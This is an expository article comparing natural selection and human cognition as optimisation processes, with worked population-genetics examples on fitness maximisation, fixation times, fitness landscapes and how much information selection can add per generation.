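# Natural selection and human cognition compared as optimisers

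## What are the two processes, and does either of them optimise?

Natural selection and human cognition are the two best-known sources of things that work. Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and venoms, and human cognition has produced bridges, vaccines and computer programs. Since Darwin's time, biologists, and later cognitive scientists and philosophers, have asked which is faster, which wastes less and which handles a wider range of problems. Such comparisons treat both as kinds of search, in which variants appear, some last, and those that last are of a kind that chance alone would almost never produce.

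### The two processes

Natural selection is the change that occurs in a population when its members differ, some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring resemble their parents. The geneticist Richard Lewontin published the usual formula in 1970, and *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, gives its parts as variation, differential fitness and heritability. Fitness here means the expected number of offspring of organisms with a given trait or genotype (genetic make-up). If some beetles in a wood are darker than the rest, birds catch fewer of the dark ones, and dark beetles have mostly dark young, the share of dark beetles rises, although no beetle has changed colour and the process involves no foresight. New variants come from mutation (errors in copying DNA) and from recombination (the shuffling of parental genes in sexual reproduction). Over enough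 generations, small improvements can accumulate into an organ as complex as an eye.

The formula is rough. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that the standard versions face counterexamples and have no simple relation to the formal models of population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene frequencies change. Selection is also only part of evolution, since a variant can spread or vanish by luck, especially in small populations.

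In this comparison, human cognition covers learning, planning and design. Learning is change in an individual's knowledge or skill through experience within a lifetime. Planning is predicting the results of possible actions before taking any of them. Design applies the same ability to artefacts, so an engineer can reject a beam on paper because it would collapse in use. Boudry and Friederich attribute the large leaps of technology to this foresight, since engineers partly understand what a change will do.

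Genes change over generations, a person learns within a lifetime, and culture changes on a timescale between the two. The artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the difference in his 2008 essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. A cat learns all its life, but what it has learned disappears when it dies. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can work out how to do what the other does. People pass on their skills through language and writing, so one generation can start where the last one stopped. This cumulative culture spreads differently from genes, because ideas travel between unrelated people of the same age as easily as from parent to child. It also makes "human cognition" an awkward unit of comparison. No single brain could have discovered most of what a modern engineer can do, and the brain itself is a product of natural selection.

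### Earlier rankings

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin called natural selection "immeasurably superior to man's feeble efforts". He meant chiefly the efforts of breeders, who choose which animals to mate but can act only on traits they notice and have only a few decades to do it. About a century later, the chemist Leslie Orgel came up with what biologists call Orgel's second rule: "Evolution is cleverer than you are." They quote it as a warning against dismissing a feature of an organism as clumsy or pointless merely because nobody has yet found its use.

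Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, reversed the ranking, placing human intelligence above natural selection. He argued that population genetics is exact enough to show how slow and wasteful natural selection is, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. He acknowledged that some of biology still surpasses technology; nobody could build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly, for example. He also acknowledged that human intelligence is too complicated for anyone to calculate its efficiency, so his comparison has a firm figure only for natural selection.

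These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Darwin and Orgel were mostly judging the products of natural selection, which have had up to billions of years to develop, while Yudkowsky was judging how fast natural selection produces them. Given enough time, a very slow process can produce better results than a fast one that started recently.

Yudkowsky used the idea of an optimisation process to compare natural selection and human cognition on the same terms. Such a process reliably produces outcomes that rank high by some ordering and are unlikely to arise by chance. If the ordering is ability to travel, a car is an extremely improbable arrangement of its parts, since a random rearrangement would almost certainly not travel at all. Whatever produced the car must therefore have been able to find one of the few working arrangements among a vast number of possible ones. This improbability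 can be measured in bits. But the definition doesn't specify the ordering, and "optimise" ordinarily suggests something stronger, that the process drives some quantity towards a maximum.

### Does natural selection maximise fitness?

If natural selection maximises anything, the obvious candidate is fitness. Evolutionary ecologists routinely assume that it does maximise fitness, but most population geneticists doubt that this assumption can be justified. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch shows that the claim has several versions. It may be about the mean fitness of a population or the behaviour of each individual in it. In either case, it may describe the state at which a population stops changing, or only the direction in which selection moves it.

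The claim about mean fitness goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 pictured a population climbing a landscape whose height is mean fitness. In the simplest genetic case he was right. Bourrat (2020), in *Adaptation, Local Frequency-Dependent and Global Frequency-Independent Selection*, sets out the formula for a single gene with two variants, or alleles, where mating is random and each genotype has a fixed chance of survival:

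Δp = [p(1 − p) / 2w̄] × dw̄/dp

Here p is the frequency of one allele, Δp is its change in a generation, and w̄ is the mean fitness. The bracket is positive as long as both alleles are present, so the allele becomes more common if that raises mean fitness and rarer if it does not. With more than one gene, selection is no longer guaranteed to increase mean fitness. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran built a two-gene model in which mean fitness falls and the population settles far from any fitness peak. Birch attributes this partly to recombination and partly to epistasis, the dependence of one gene's effect on which other genes are present. A gene that helped a parent can harm offspring that inherit it alongside different genes.

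According to the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930, fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Fisher compared this result with the second law of thermodynamics. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that Fisher was right, but that he had meant only part of the change in mean fitness. Until then, the theorem had seemed to imply that mean fitness could never fall, because a variance cannot be negative. Others kept finding cases in which it did fall, so many concluded that the theorem held only under special conditions.

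The algebra is short. Give each allele i an average effect βᵢ, its contribution to its carriers' fitness according to the additive model that best fits the population. If pᵢ is the allele's frequency, mean fitness is 2Σpᵢβᵢ. Writing the next generation's values with a prime, the total change in mean fitness is

2Σ(p′ᵢβ′ᵢ − pᵢβᵢ).

Fisher's part of it keeps the average effects at their old values and lets only the frequencies change:

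2Σ(p′ᵢ − pᵢ)βᵢ = σ²_A / w̄

The symbol σ²_A is the additive genetic variance, the share of the variation in fitness that the average effects account for. (The division by w̄ belongs to models with separate generations; Fisher worked in continuous time.) The theorem leaves out every change in the β's. Some of those changes come from climate, crowding or predators, and some from the changed mixture of genes in the population, which Fisher also classed as environment. On Price's reading, selection always improves a population's fit to the conditions of a moment earlier. Those conditions keep shifting, and by any fixed standard mean fitness is "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase".

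A game from evolutionary theory illustrates this, with numbers from Grafen (2018), *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*. Animals with a baseline of 5 offspring each meet in pairs over a resource worth 2.5 more. A Hawk fights for it and a Dove gives way. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes everything, and two Doves share, gaining 1.25 each. Two Hawks lose 5 offspring between them by fighting, so even with the resource included, each ends up 1.25 below the baseline on average. If h is the share of Hawks, a Hawk can expect 7.5 − 3.75h offspring and a Dove 6.25 − 1.25h, and the population mean is 6.25 − 2.5h².

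| Share of Hawks | Offspring per Hawk | Offspring per Dove | Population mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.1 | 7.125 | 6.125 | 6.225 |
| 0.3 | 6.375 | 5.875 | 6.025 |
| 0.5 | 5.625 | 5.625 | 5.625 |

Hawks do better than Doves until they make up half the population, so their share rises to one half and stays there. Mean fitness falls at every step on the way, by a tenth in all, even though selection is the only thing changing the population and Fisher's theorem holds throughout. Suppose Hawks and Doves breed true and Hawks start at a share of 0.1. One generation later their share is about 0.114. The part of the change in mean fitness that Fisher's theorem describes is +0.01446, exactly the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. But both types do worse when there are more Hawks, which contributes −0.02221, so the total change is −0.00775.

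Alan Grafen, an Oxford biologist who has defended the view that selection optimises, does not dispute cases like this one but considers them irrelevant. He argues in the 2018 paper that selection works without foresight, so what happens to fitnesses after it has acted should not count as its effect. Mean fitness is also a poor measure of adaptation. If food or space keeps a population at a constant size, its mean fitness on a suitable scale stays the same, while useful traits spread just as they would otherwise. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, adds that field biologists never had mean fitness in mind. Someone who asks why a bird lays four eggs wants to know which of the clutch sizes it could manage would leave the most descendants. Grafen proved links between problems of this kind, about an individual and its options, and the equations for gene frequencies.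 One of them is that if every individual already does the best it can, selection is not expected to change any gene frequency, and no feasible alternative would spread if it appeared.

Warren Ewens, a mathematical geneticist, rejects the idea that Fisher's part of the change is the part due to selection, and Birch agrees with him. Selection changes gene frequencies, and the new frequencies change the average effects, so selection causes some of the change that the theorem omits. In the Hawks and Doves example, the −0.02221 arises only because selection has made Hawks more common. Ewens offered another reading in *What is the Gene Trying to Do?* (2011). As Birch summarises it, Fisher's quantity is the part of the change that one can calculate without knowing who mates with whom, which is interesting but has nothing to do with maximising.

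Birch challenges Grafen's links with the case of sickle-cell anaemia. People with one copy of the sickle-cell allele have some protection against malaria, those with two copies have a severe blood disease, and those with none have neither the protection nor the disease. If everyone in a population carries exactly one copy, everyone has the best available phenotype (the organism's body and behaviour), and Grafen's conditions hold. Yet under random mating a quarter of the children will have two copies and a quarter will have none, so the population leaves that state at once. It settles with all three genotypes present, and many of its members then lack the best phenotype. Grafen himself has drawn attention to such cases. Birch objects that the links concern a special state that need not be an equilibrium, and that they are equally compatible with populations that cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors,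 and never improve.

The philosopher Samir Okasha comes to a similar conclusion in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to Wilson's review, Okasha holds that no theoretical argument justifies the general claim that selection maximises fitness, so the case for widespread adaptation has to rest on evidence. In the chapter *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, however, Okasha grants that Fisher's result points to a weak sense in which selection is an optimising process.

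Others have tried to defend a stronger sense in which selection optimises by looking over longer periods or at more populations. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops, set by the details of its genetics, before it reaches a final stop where each individual does the best it can given what the others do. Bourrat proposes looking at many local populations together over long periods, so that the dependence of fitness on local frequencies largely averages out. Both proposals need conditions to last, and whether they do is an empirical question for each trait. Birch reaches roughly the same position. Some traits come close to the best of the feasible alternatives, and biologists can ask what special circumstances allowed this. The sceptics have the better argument on the general question, but they refute only the claim that selection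 is guaranteed to optimise, and they accept that it built the eye.

### One process or many?

Talk of "evolution" as a single designer hides another difficulty. Yudkowsky writes of "evolutions" in the plural, because the gene pool of each species changes separately. Whatever makes foxes better at catching rabbits makes life harder for rabbits, and the reverse, so that a good deal of improvement in one lineage goes to cancelling improvement in another. Nor do solutions travel. If a new venom evolves in snakes, foxes gain nothing by it. (Bacteria do pass genes between lineages fairly often, as Boudry and Friederich note, and plants and animals do so now and then.)

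Conflict of this kind can occur even inside one organism. Wilson discusses flowering plants in which genes in the mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of the cell, make the plant male-sterile. Mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through seeds, not pollen, so a mitochondrial gene that suppresses pollen can spread even though it puts the plant's other genes at a disadvantage. There is therefore no single ranking of outcomes for all of life, and sometimes not even for all the genes in one plant.

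### Do people optimise?

People also work at cross-purposes, and the claim that even one person maximises anything has been disputed as much as the claim about fitness. Economists long modelled people as maximisers of utility, a number representing how well an outcome satisfies someone's preferences. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, objected in two papers of 1955 and 1956 that nobody has the information or computing capacity to do this. He proposed that people satisfice, which means they set a level that would be good enough and take the first option that reaches it. In one of his examples, a homeowner fixes an acceptable price and sells once an offer meets it. The level can rise if good options are easy to find and fall if they are not. The 1956 paper applies the idea to a simple foraging creature that survives perfectly well on a few rules of thumb, without comparing all the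 paths it might take.

Some psychologists replied by taking into account the time and effort that thinking requires. *Resource-Rational Analysis* (Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, 2020) defines the best procedure as the one that gives the highest value of the resulting decision after subtracting the time and effort spent reaching it. A person who follows such a procedure need not have calculated that it is the best, since learning or evolution may have put it in place.

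Suppose that in Simon's example of selling a house, offers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to be anywhere between 200,000 and 300,000, and waiting for each further offer costs the seller 2,000. The seller should hold out as long as the expected gain from one more offer exceeds that cost. With a threshold of t thousand, the expected gain is (300 − t)²/200 thousand, which equals 2,000 when the threshold is 280,000. The best policy is therefore to accept the first offer of at least 280,000. If each wait costs 8,000, the threshold drops to 260,000. Satisficing with the right threshold is optimal in this example.

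The weakness of the reply is that the costs are seldom known independently. An analyst who is free to choose them can make almost any behaviour look optimal, much as a biologist can make almost any trait look optimal by defining the feasible alternatives narrowly enough. The approach can be tested when someone measures the costs first and then predicts the behaviour. Some findings are also hard to fit into it. For example, people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no utility function over those three options can represent such preferences.

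### The sense that remains

Yudkowsky had already conceded that neither evolution nor humans have consistent utility functions, and that describing either as an optimisation process is an approximation. His definition survives the objections because it does not require the outcome to be the best possible, one quantity to rise without interruption, or the same ordering to apply everywhere. An eye qualifies if it forms a far sharper image than a random arrangement of the same tissue would, whether or not a better eye is possible. The seller who gets 280,000 also qualifies, even if someone would have paid 290,000 the following week.

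A definition this weak needs restrictions. Any pebble ranks first in the ordering "most similar to this pebble", so erosion would count as a highly effective optimiser. The ordering therefore has to be specified before anyone looks at the particular outcome, and the process has to reach the high end of it repeatedly. Natural selection meets these requirements for image-forming eyes, which evolved independently in several lineages, but not for the mean fitness of Hawks and Doves. People meet them when selling houses, but not when their preferences are circular. The ordering for people can often be taken from the goals they state. A biologist has to infer the ordering for natural selection from which variants spread and under what conditions, and has to do so again for each lineage and trait.

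## How long does natural selection take to spread and build an improvement?

Population geneticists usually estimate the speed of natural selection by calculating how likely a single new mutation is to spread, and how many generations it takes to reach fixation, the point at which the whole population carries it. Both depend on the selection coefficient, s, which is the proportional advantage in offspring that the mutation gives its bearers. If bearers leave 3% more offspring than non-bearers, s is 0.03.

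### A single new mutation

Most beneficial mutations disappear. A new one exists in a single copy, and its bearer may die young for reasons that have nothing to do with the mutation. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the odds in 1927. Suppose each copy leaves a random number of copies in the next generation, with mean 1 + s and a Poisson distribution (the standard distribution for counts of independent rare events). Let P be the chance that a copy's descendants never die out. They die out only if every copy in the next generation founds a line that dies out, which gives

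1 − P = e^(−(1 + s)P)

For small s the right-hand side is close to 1 − (1 + s)P + P²/2. Cancelling terms leaves sP = P²/2, so P is about 2s. A mutation with a 3% advantage therefore has about a 6% probability of spreading, and more than a third of such mutations vanish in the first generation. Population size does not appear in the result because chance determines whether the mutation spreads while its copies are still few. If offspring numbers vary more than the Poisson distribution allows, for instance when a few males father most of the young, the probability of spreading is lower.

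Once a variant is common enough for luck to matter little, the ratio of bearers to non-bearers grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. In a population of N individuals that ratio starts at about 1/N, with one bearer, and reaches about N when one non-bearer is left. It has to grow N²-fold, which takes ln(N²)/ln(1 + s) generations, or approximately

2 ln(N) / s

With s = 0.03 and N = 100,000, this comes to 768 generations. With s = 0.01 and N = 1,000,000, it comes to 2,763 generations, or about 77,000 years at 28 years per generation. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives both cases, and uses a million in the second because that is an estimate of the human population in hunter-gatherer times. Population size makes little difference because the time grows only with its logarithm. Raising N from 100,000 to 500,000 in the first case adds 107 generations, whereas halving the advantage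 would add 768.

Much of this time passes while the variant is very rare or almost universal. In the first case, it needs about 230 generations to reach 1% of the population, 306 to go from 1% to 99%, and another 230 to spread to everyone. The formula slightly overestimates the total, because variants that escape early loss have usually had a lucky start, which shortens the early phase by somewhat under a hundred generations.

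Neither formula includes the wait for the mutation to occur. In a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million bases in each generation, a particular change occurs about once in 100 generations. If it has a 6% chance of surviving, a successful copy appears about once in 1,700 generations, which is nearly twice the 921 generations it then needs to spread.

### Parts that depend on each other

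Some parts of an organ are useless without others. Suppose variant B gives a 5% advantage to individuals that also have variant A, and none to anyone else. If 1% of the population has A, and recombination keeps separating the two, a copy of B helps only one time in a hundred. Its average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. Once everyone has A, B's advantage is 5% and its chance of spreading is about 10%.

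Yudkowsky concludes that complex adaptations have to evolve one change at a time. The first part, A, must be useful by itself, and it spreads over about a thousand generations. A second part, B, can then spread because A is already there, and after that an altered version of A that works only with B can spread. By the end neither part works without the other, although each change was an improvement when it appeared. He estimates that a new complex adaptation takes several million years.

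The 0.1% figure assumes that A stays at 1% of the population, so it is too low when A is spreading. A few copies of B may survive by luck until A is more common. If A has a 1% advantage of its own, B's chance is about 0.7%, which is still less than a tenth of what it would be if A were universal. Successive steps can also overlap, because B can spread before A reaches fixation. When half the population has A, B already has an average advantage of 2.5%. Improvements that do not depend on each other can spread at the same time. The pace therefore depends on the longest chain of parts that each need the one before, and in an organ with a hundred parts that chain may be much shorter than a hundred.

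### Where these estimates are too slow

Many populations don't need to wait for a new mutation, because they already contain variants that were neutral or slightly harmful until conditions changed. If a tenth of a population of 100,000 carries such a variant, the variant is very unlikely to disappear by chance. With a 3% advantage, it spreads from 10% to 90% of the population in 146 generations.

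Traits such as body size or milk yield depend on very many genes, so selection can move them a long way by slightly changing the frequency of each variant, without any variant having to reach fixation. Barton (2022) reports in *The “New Synthesis”* that almost any trait in almost any population responds steadily when breeders select for it, and that in large populations the response continues for at least hundreds of generations. Most of this response comes from variation present at the start, which recombination combines into genotypes that no member of the original population had. In Barton's simulation, the best value of a trait suddenly moves by about 12 genetic standard deviations, and the population's average reaches it within 50 generations.

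This supply has a limit. The geneticist Alan Robertson showed that, when very many genes of tiny effect are involved, the total response to selection is about 2Nₑ times the change in the first generation. Nₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would undergo the same amount of random genetic change. Barton doubts that this model of many tiny effects holds over evolutionary timescales. The model explains how selection can rapidly make an existing trait larger or smaller, but it explains much less about where a new organ comes from.

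Selection can also be far stronger than 3%. If carriers of a variant leave one and a half times as many offspring as non-carriers, the variant goes from 1% to 99% of the population in about 23 generations.

In large populations of microbes, mutations arise with almost no delay. If ten billion bacteria each copy their DNA with one error per ten billion bases, every position in the genome changes in about one cell per generation. But bacteria recombine only irregularly, so two useful mutations that arise in different cells often cannot combine in one genome. Their lineages compete instead, and many useful mutations disappear when lineages with better ones outcompete those that carry them.

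### Measured rates

The microbiologist Richard Lenski started the longest laboratory record of natural selection on 24 February 1988, with 12 initially identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. By 2019, according to *The 2019 mathematical oncology roadmap*, they had passed 70,000 generations. Each day the researchers move a hundredth of every culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria divide between six and seven times to regain their numbers. The team also freezes samples at intervals, so it can revive an ancestor and let it compete with its descendants. After 50,000 generations the descendants grew about 70% faster than the ancestor. About half of that gain came in the first 5,000 generations, or roughly two years, but fitness kept rising even though conditions had hardly changed.

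Fruit flies outdoors have changed much faster per generation. For *Direct observation of adaptive tracking on ecological time scales in Drosophila*, Rudman, Greenblum and colleagues (2022) set up ten cages in Pennsylvania, each a two-metre cube. On 15 July 2014 they put 1,000 flies into each cage, all from a mixed stock bred from 80 inbred strains. They followed the populations until the first hard frost on 7 November, about ten generations later. The larger populations reached about 100,000 adults. About once a month they collected eggs and raised the flies in the laboratory for three generations before measuring them, so that any difference had to be inherited. They also sequenced flies from each cage at five points in the season.

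All six traits that Rudman and colleagues measured evolved in the same way across the cages. The number of eggs per female rose by an average of 61% per interval, each of which spanned one to four generations. At the sites in the genome that changed most consistently, the frequencies of variants moved by 2 to 8 percentage points per interval. Rudman and colleagues estimate that this takes selection of about 10 to 50% per interval, acting on at least 165 separate regions. To check that these changes were not chance fluctuations, they identified the changing sites from nine cages and looked at the same sites in the remaining cage. In 28 of 30 tests over the first three intervals, the sites in the remaining cage had shifted in the same direction.

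Much of this movement cancelled out. The flies' resistance to drying changed direction during the season, so its net change by October was smaller than its change in the first ten days. Sites that stood out when Rudman and colleagues compared only the first and last samples had moved by about 0.6 points a month, whereas those that stood out in a single month often moved by more than 2. A slow average over a long period can therefore hide rapid selection in opposite directions. Ten generations are too few for new mutations to contribute much, so the experiment shows how fast flies can use variation they already have. Part of the first change was also adjustment from the laboratory to the field. Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Broad geographic sampling reveals the shared basis and environmental correlates*, found matching seasonal shifts among 20 wild populations across North America and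 Europe.

For humans, the best evidence now comes from ancient DNA. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. Migration also changes gene frequencies, often by more than selection does. To separate the two effects, the researchers predicted each person's variants from their genetic similarity to everyone else in the data, then tested whether knowing when the person lived improved the prediction. They found 479 places in the genome with a more than 99% probability of selection in a consistent direction.

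The median selection coefficient at these places was 0.86%, excluding HLA, a dense region of immune genes. A variant with that advantage needs about 1,070 generations, or 30,000 years, to go from 1% to 99%. Some variants changed much faster. One HLA variant, which today greatly increases the risk of coeliac disease, went from almost nothing to about 20% of gene copies in 4,000 years, with a coefficient of 4.4%. A variant of the gene TYK2 rose from about 0 to 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to about 3%. People with two copies are highly susceptible to tuberculosis, so the fall may reflect the spread of that disease.

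The study had little power to detect variants with weaker benefits, so its median is not typical of beneficial variants in general. Such estimates also depend heavily on how well the analysis corrects for migration. Of 38 places in the genome outside HLA that earlier studies had reported as under selection, 20 did not pass the new test, mostly for that reason.

If hundreds of variants had kept selection coefficients this large for tens of thousands of years, many would now be fixed in some populations and not in others. Geneticists know of only a handful of such differences, so Akbari and colleagues infer that the coefficients must have changed over time. About a third of the favoured variants are ancestral, and another third are roughly ten times older than they would be if they had always spread at the measured rate. Consistent selection accounts for only about 2% of the changes in gene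 frequency that the study recorded. The formula for fixation time assumes that a variant's advantage stays constant for hundreds or thousands of generations. This seems to have been rare in people, partly because farming and new ways of living kept changing which variants were useful.

### Peaks that selection cannot reach in time

Lenski's bacteria had not run out of improvements after 50,000 generations, even in a constant environment. Biologists have often assumed that a population would soon run out under these conditions. They picture a fitness landscape in which each genotype is a point, its height is its fitness, and its neighbours are the genotypes one mutation away. A genotype with no fitter neighbour is a local peak, and selection acting on one mutation at a time stops there.

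Epistasis, in which a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present, limits the orders in which selection can accumulate mutations. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2006 experiment in which researchers built all 32 combinations of five mutations that together give *E. coli* strong resistance to an antibiotic. The five mutations can occur in 120 orders, but resistance increases at every step in only 18 of them. Larger experiments have since found fitness landscapes with many peaks where the high ones are easy to reach, despite the older worry that epistasis would leave populations stuck on low peaks.

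Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, identified a different obstacle, which is that the climb to a fitness peak can take too many steps even when there is only one peak and a short path to it. He built an example in which genes come in pairs and the fittest available mutation always takes over the population. With one pair, the population reaches the peak in two steps. With each added pair, it must follow the whole of the old path, change the two new genes, and then take as many steps as the old path took to return the old genes to where they began. Changing only the two new genes would have been enough, and each change would have raised fitness, but at every step of the old path another mutation raised it more.

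| Number of genes | Shortest uphill route | Route the population takes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 steps | 2 steps |
| 4 | 2 steps | 6 steps |
| 6 | 2 steps | 14 steps |
| 20 | 2 steps | 2,046 steps |
| 120 | 2 steps | about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ steps |

At one step per second, the route for 120 genes would take about five times the age of the universe. Even if every fitter mutant is equally likely to take over, the number of steps on some single-peaked landscapes still grows faster than any power of the number of genes.

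The result is more general for landscapes with stronger epistasis. In the NK model, a standard model of such landscapes, each gene's contribution to fitness depends on K other genes. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, proved that even with K as low as 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long. If some problems of finding a local optimum have no fast solution, as is standardly assumed in computer science, then no procedure can quickly find a local peak on every NK landscape. This limit also applies to a human engineer with a full description of the landscape, so the result does not favour human cognition over natural selection. On the landscape in the table, by contrast, anyone who could look two steps ahead from the start would find the peak at once.

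These proofs concern the worst possible landscapes, and nobody knows how common such landscapes are in nature. Srivastava and colleagues warn against applying the proofs to real populations, since the models leave out much of biology. Kaznatcheev also treats the question as open, but he suggests Lenski's bacteria as a possible example of a population on a hard landscape. On such a landscape, the advantage of the best available mutation has to shrink as a power law, more slowly than exponentially, as the population climbs. The bacteria's fitness has followed a power-law curve, but this is weak evidence, because a large supply of mutations with diminishing returns would produce much the same curve.

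On a smooth fitness landscape, where a mutation that helps one genotype helps every other, a population reaches the single peak quickly whichever uphill steps it takes. In *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024), Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez describe a larger class of landscapes on which many rules for choosing the next step are quick, including picking any fitter mutant at random. But always picking the fittest mutant can take too long on some of these landscapes. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues calculated that on many landscapes the time needed to find a sequence with a new function grows exponentially with the sequence's length, even when selection favours steps towards the target from a wide area around it.

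A population may lose very little fitness by not reaching an exact peak. Kaznatcheev showed that even on the hard NK landscapes, if the fittest mutant always takes over, a population soon reaches a genotype that no single mutation can improve by more than a small percentage. Only the last, very small improvements take infeasibly long to exhaust. In an ordinary population of N individuals, chance overwhelms any advantage much smaller than 1/N, so selection could not reliably act on the smallest of these improvements anyway.

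## How much information can natural selection add in a generation?

Fixation times describe one variant at a time. To estimate how fast selection can improve a whole genome, geneticists have measured its effects in bits since about 1960, and several have tried to find the maximum number of bits a species can gain per generation. Their estimates range from less than one to thousands. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of information and different assumptions about recombination.

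### The one-bit limit

The geneticist Motoo Kimura defined genetic information by improbability, so that a genotype with probability P of arising by chance contains −log₂P bits. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, related the gain in information to the substitutional load, L, which is the fitness a population forgoes while a better variant is still replacing a worse one. The rate of gain, H, is

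H = L / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 L bits per generation

The reason is easiest to see in organisms with one copy of each gene. A variant with advantage s and frequency p spreads at the rate sp(1 − p), while the population's average fitness is s(1 − p) below that of the best type. Summed from a starting frequency p₀ to fixation, this shortfall is ln(1/p₀). The advantage s cancels out because a weaker variant causes a smaller shortfall each generation but takes longer to spread. The information gained is log₂(1/p₀), since a randomly chosen individual originally had a probability p₀ of carrying the variant. The ratio of this information to the total shortfall gives Kimura's formula.

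Kimura put the load at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), he estimated from this rate that higher animals have gained about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, which corresponds to roughly one generation a year. He derived the 0.199 from his hypothesis that evolution adjusts mutation rates to keep the total load as small as possible, so the figure of 0.29 bits depends on that hypothesis being right.

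Robert Worden, a theorist at University College London, derived a similar limit in 1995 from the number of offspring. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates it and defends it against later criticism. If each pair has n offspring on average and the population stays the same size, two of the n survive to breed. Picking two out of n amounts to halving a set log₂(n/2) times, so

maximum long-term gain ≈ log₂(n/2) bits per generation

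With four offspring per pair, the limit is one bit per generation, and with 16 it is three. This is the total for the whole species, across all its traits.

Worden counts only information that shows in the phenotype. A species whose members all have blue eyes has one bit more than a species in which half have blue eyes and half have brown. Similarly, a species whose members' weights vary by 5 kg around the average has one bit more than one whose members' weights vary by 10 kg. He allows for short-lived exceptions. For example, if moles lost their eyes through a single genetic switch but kept the genes for building them, their descendants could regain a complex organ within a few generations.

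### MacKay's model with recombination

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999 and repeated it in a 2003 textbook. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies. The population gains at most about one bit per generation if new variation comes only from mutation, but on the order of √G bits if it comes from recombination.

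The square root comes from the spread of fitness in the population. Random genomes have G/2 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5√G. The mean of the upper half of a normal distribution is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations above the overall mean, so removing the less fit half of the population raises the average by about 0.4√G good positions. The survivors vary less than the original population, but recombination restores most of the spread by mixing their genes, so the next round of selection gains nearly as much. After a few generations the gain settles at about 0.31√G per generation, then declines slowly as good positions become more common. If the population is large enough, every position is good after about 2.5√G generations. For a genome of 100 million positions that is 25,000 generations, compared with 50 million at a rate of one position per generation.

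The number of good positions differs from the amount of information. The programmer Wei Dai, who took part in an online debate about these limits in 2007, pointed out that ten bits that each have a 60% chance of being correct convey only 0.29 bits, not six. A position that is good with probability p carries 1 − h(p) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For MacKay's model with 100 million positions, this formula gives the following figures.

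| Generation | Share of positions that are good | Good positions gained in that generation | Bits gained in that generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.004% | 4,000 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 50.3% | 3,100 | 56 |
| 12,600 | 85% | 2,200 | 5,600 |

The first generation gains less than one bit, as Kimura and Worden would expect. Later generations gain far more, and the average over the whole process is about 4,000 bits per generation, so MacKay's square root holds even by the stricter measure. The gain increases because recombination lets each individual inherit from many ancestors. Without recombination, an individual has one ancestor in each earlier generation, and its line of descent has passed through one halving per generation. With recombination, it has two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents, each of whom survived a separate halving, and its genome can combine what selection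 kept in all those lines. *A mathematical analysis of the evolutionary benefits of sexual reproduction* (2015) proves that sexual reproduction raises mean fitness more efficiently in an infinite population when gene effects are additive.

### Does fitness add up?

Worden's main objection to MacKay is that the effects of genes on fitness aren't additive. A protein works only if its chain of amino acids folds correctly, and folding is nothing like a sum of separate contributions. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if any one of its enzymes fails, so fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. The same applies to an eye or a brain, whose parts have to fit together. Worden also finds it incredible that the 2^G possible genotypes should have only G + 1 levels of fitness.

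The objection holds for new organs but not in general. MacKay's result still applies if effects on fitness multiply instead of adding, because his form of selection uses only the ranking of individuals, and ranking them by the product of the effects gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the effects' logarithms. The result requires many small effects that combine roughly independently, though they need not be equal. The success of breeders suggests that much existing variation is like this. MacKay claimed only that fitness is roughly additive for small changes to a genome that already works, which excludes a protein that does not yet fold or an organ that lacks an essential part.

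To show how slow evolution must be, Worden imagines a new trait, such as a sense organ for electric fields, that requires 40 bits of design and increases fitness by 20%. The chance of getting all 40 bits at once is about one in a trillion, so he divides the trait into ten stages of four bits, with each stage adding 2% to fitness. About one individual in 16 has the right four bits for the first stage by chance. With a 2% advantage, the variant with these bits needs about 130 generations to grow from one sixteenth of the population to half of it, and then the next stage can begin. The ten stages take 1,300 generations to add 40 bits, which is about 0.03 bits per generation.

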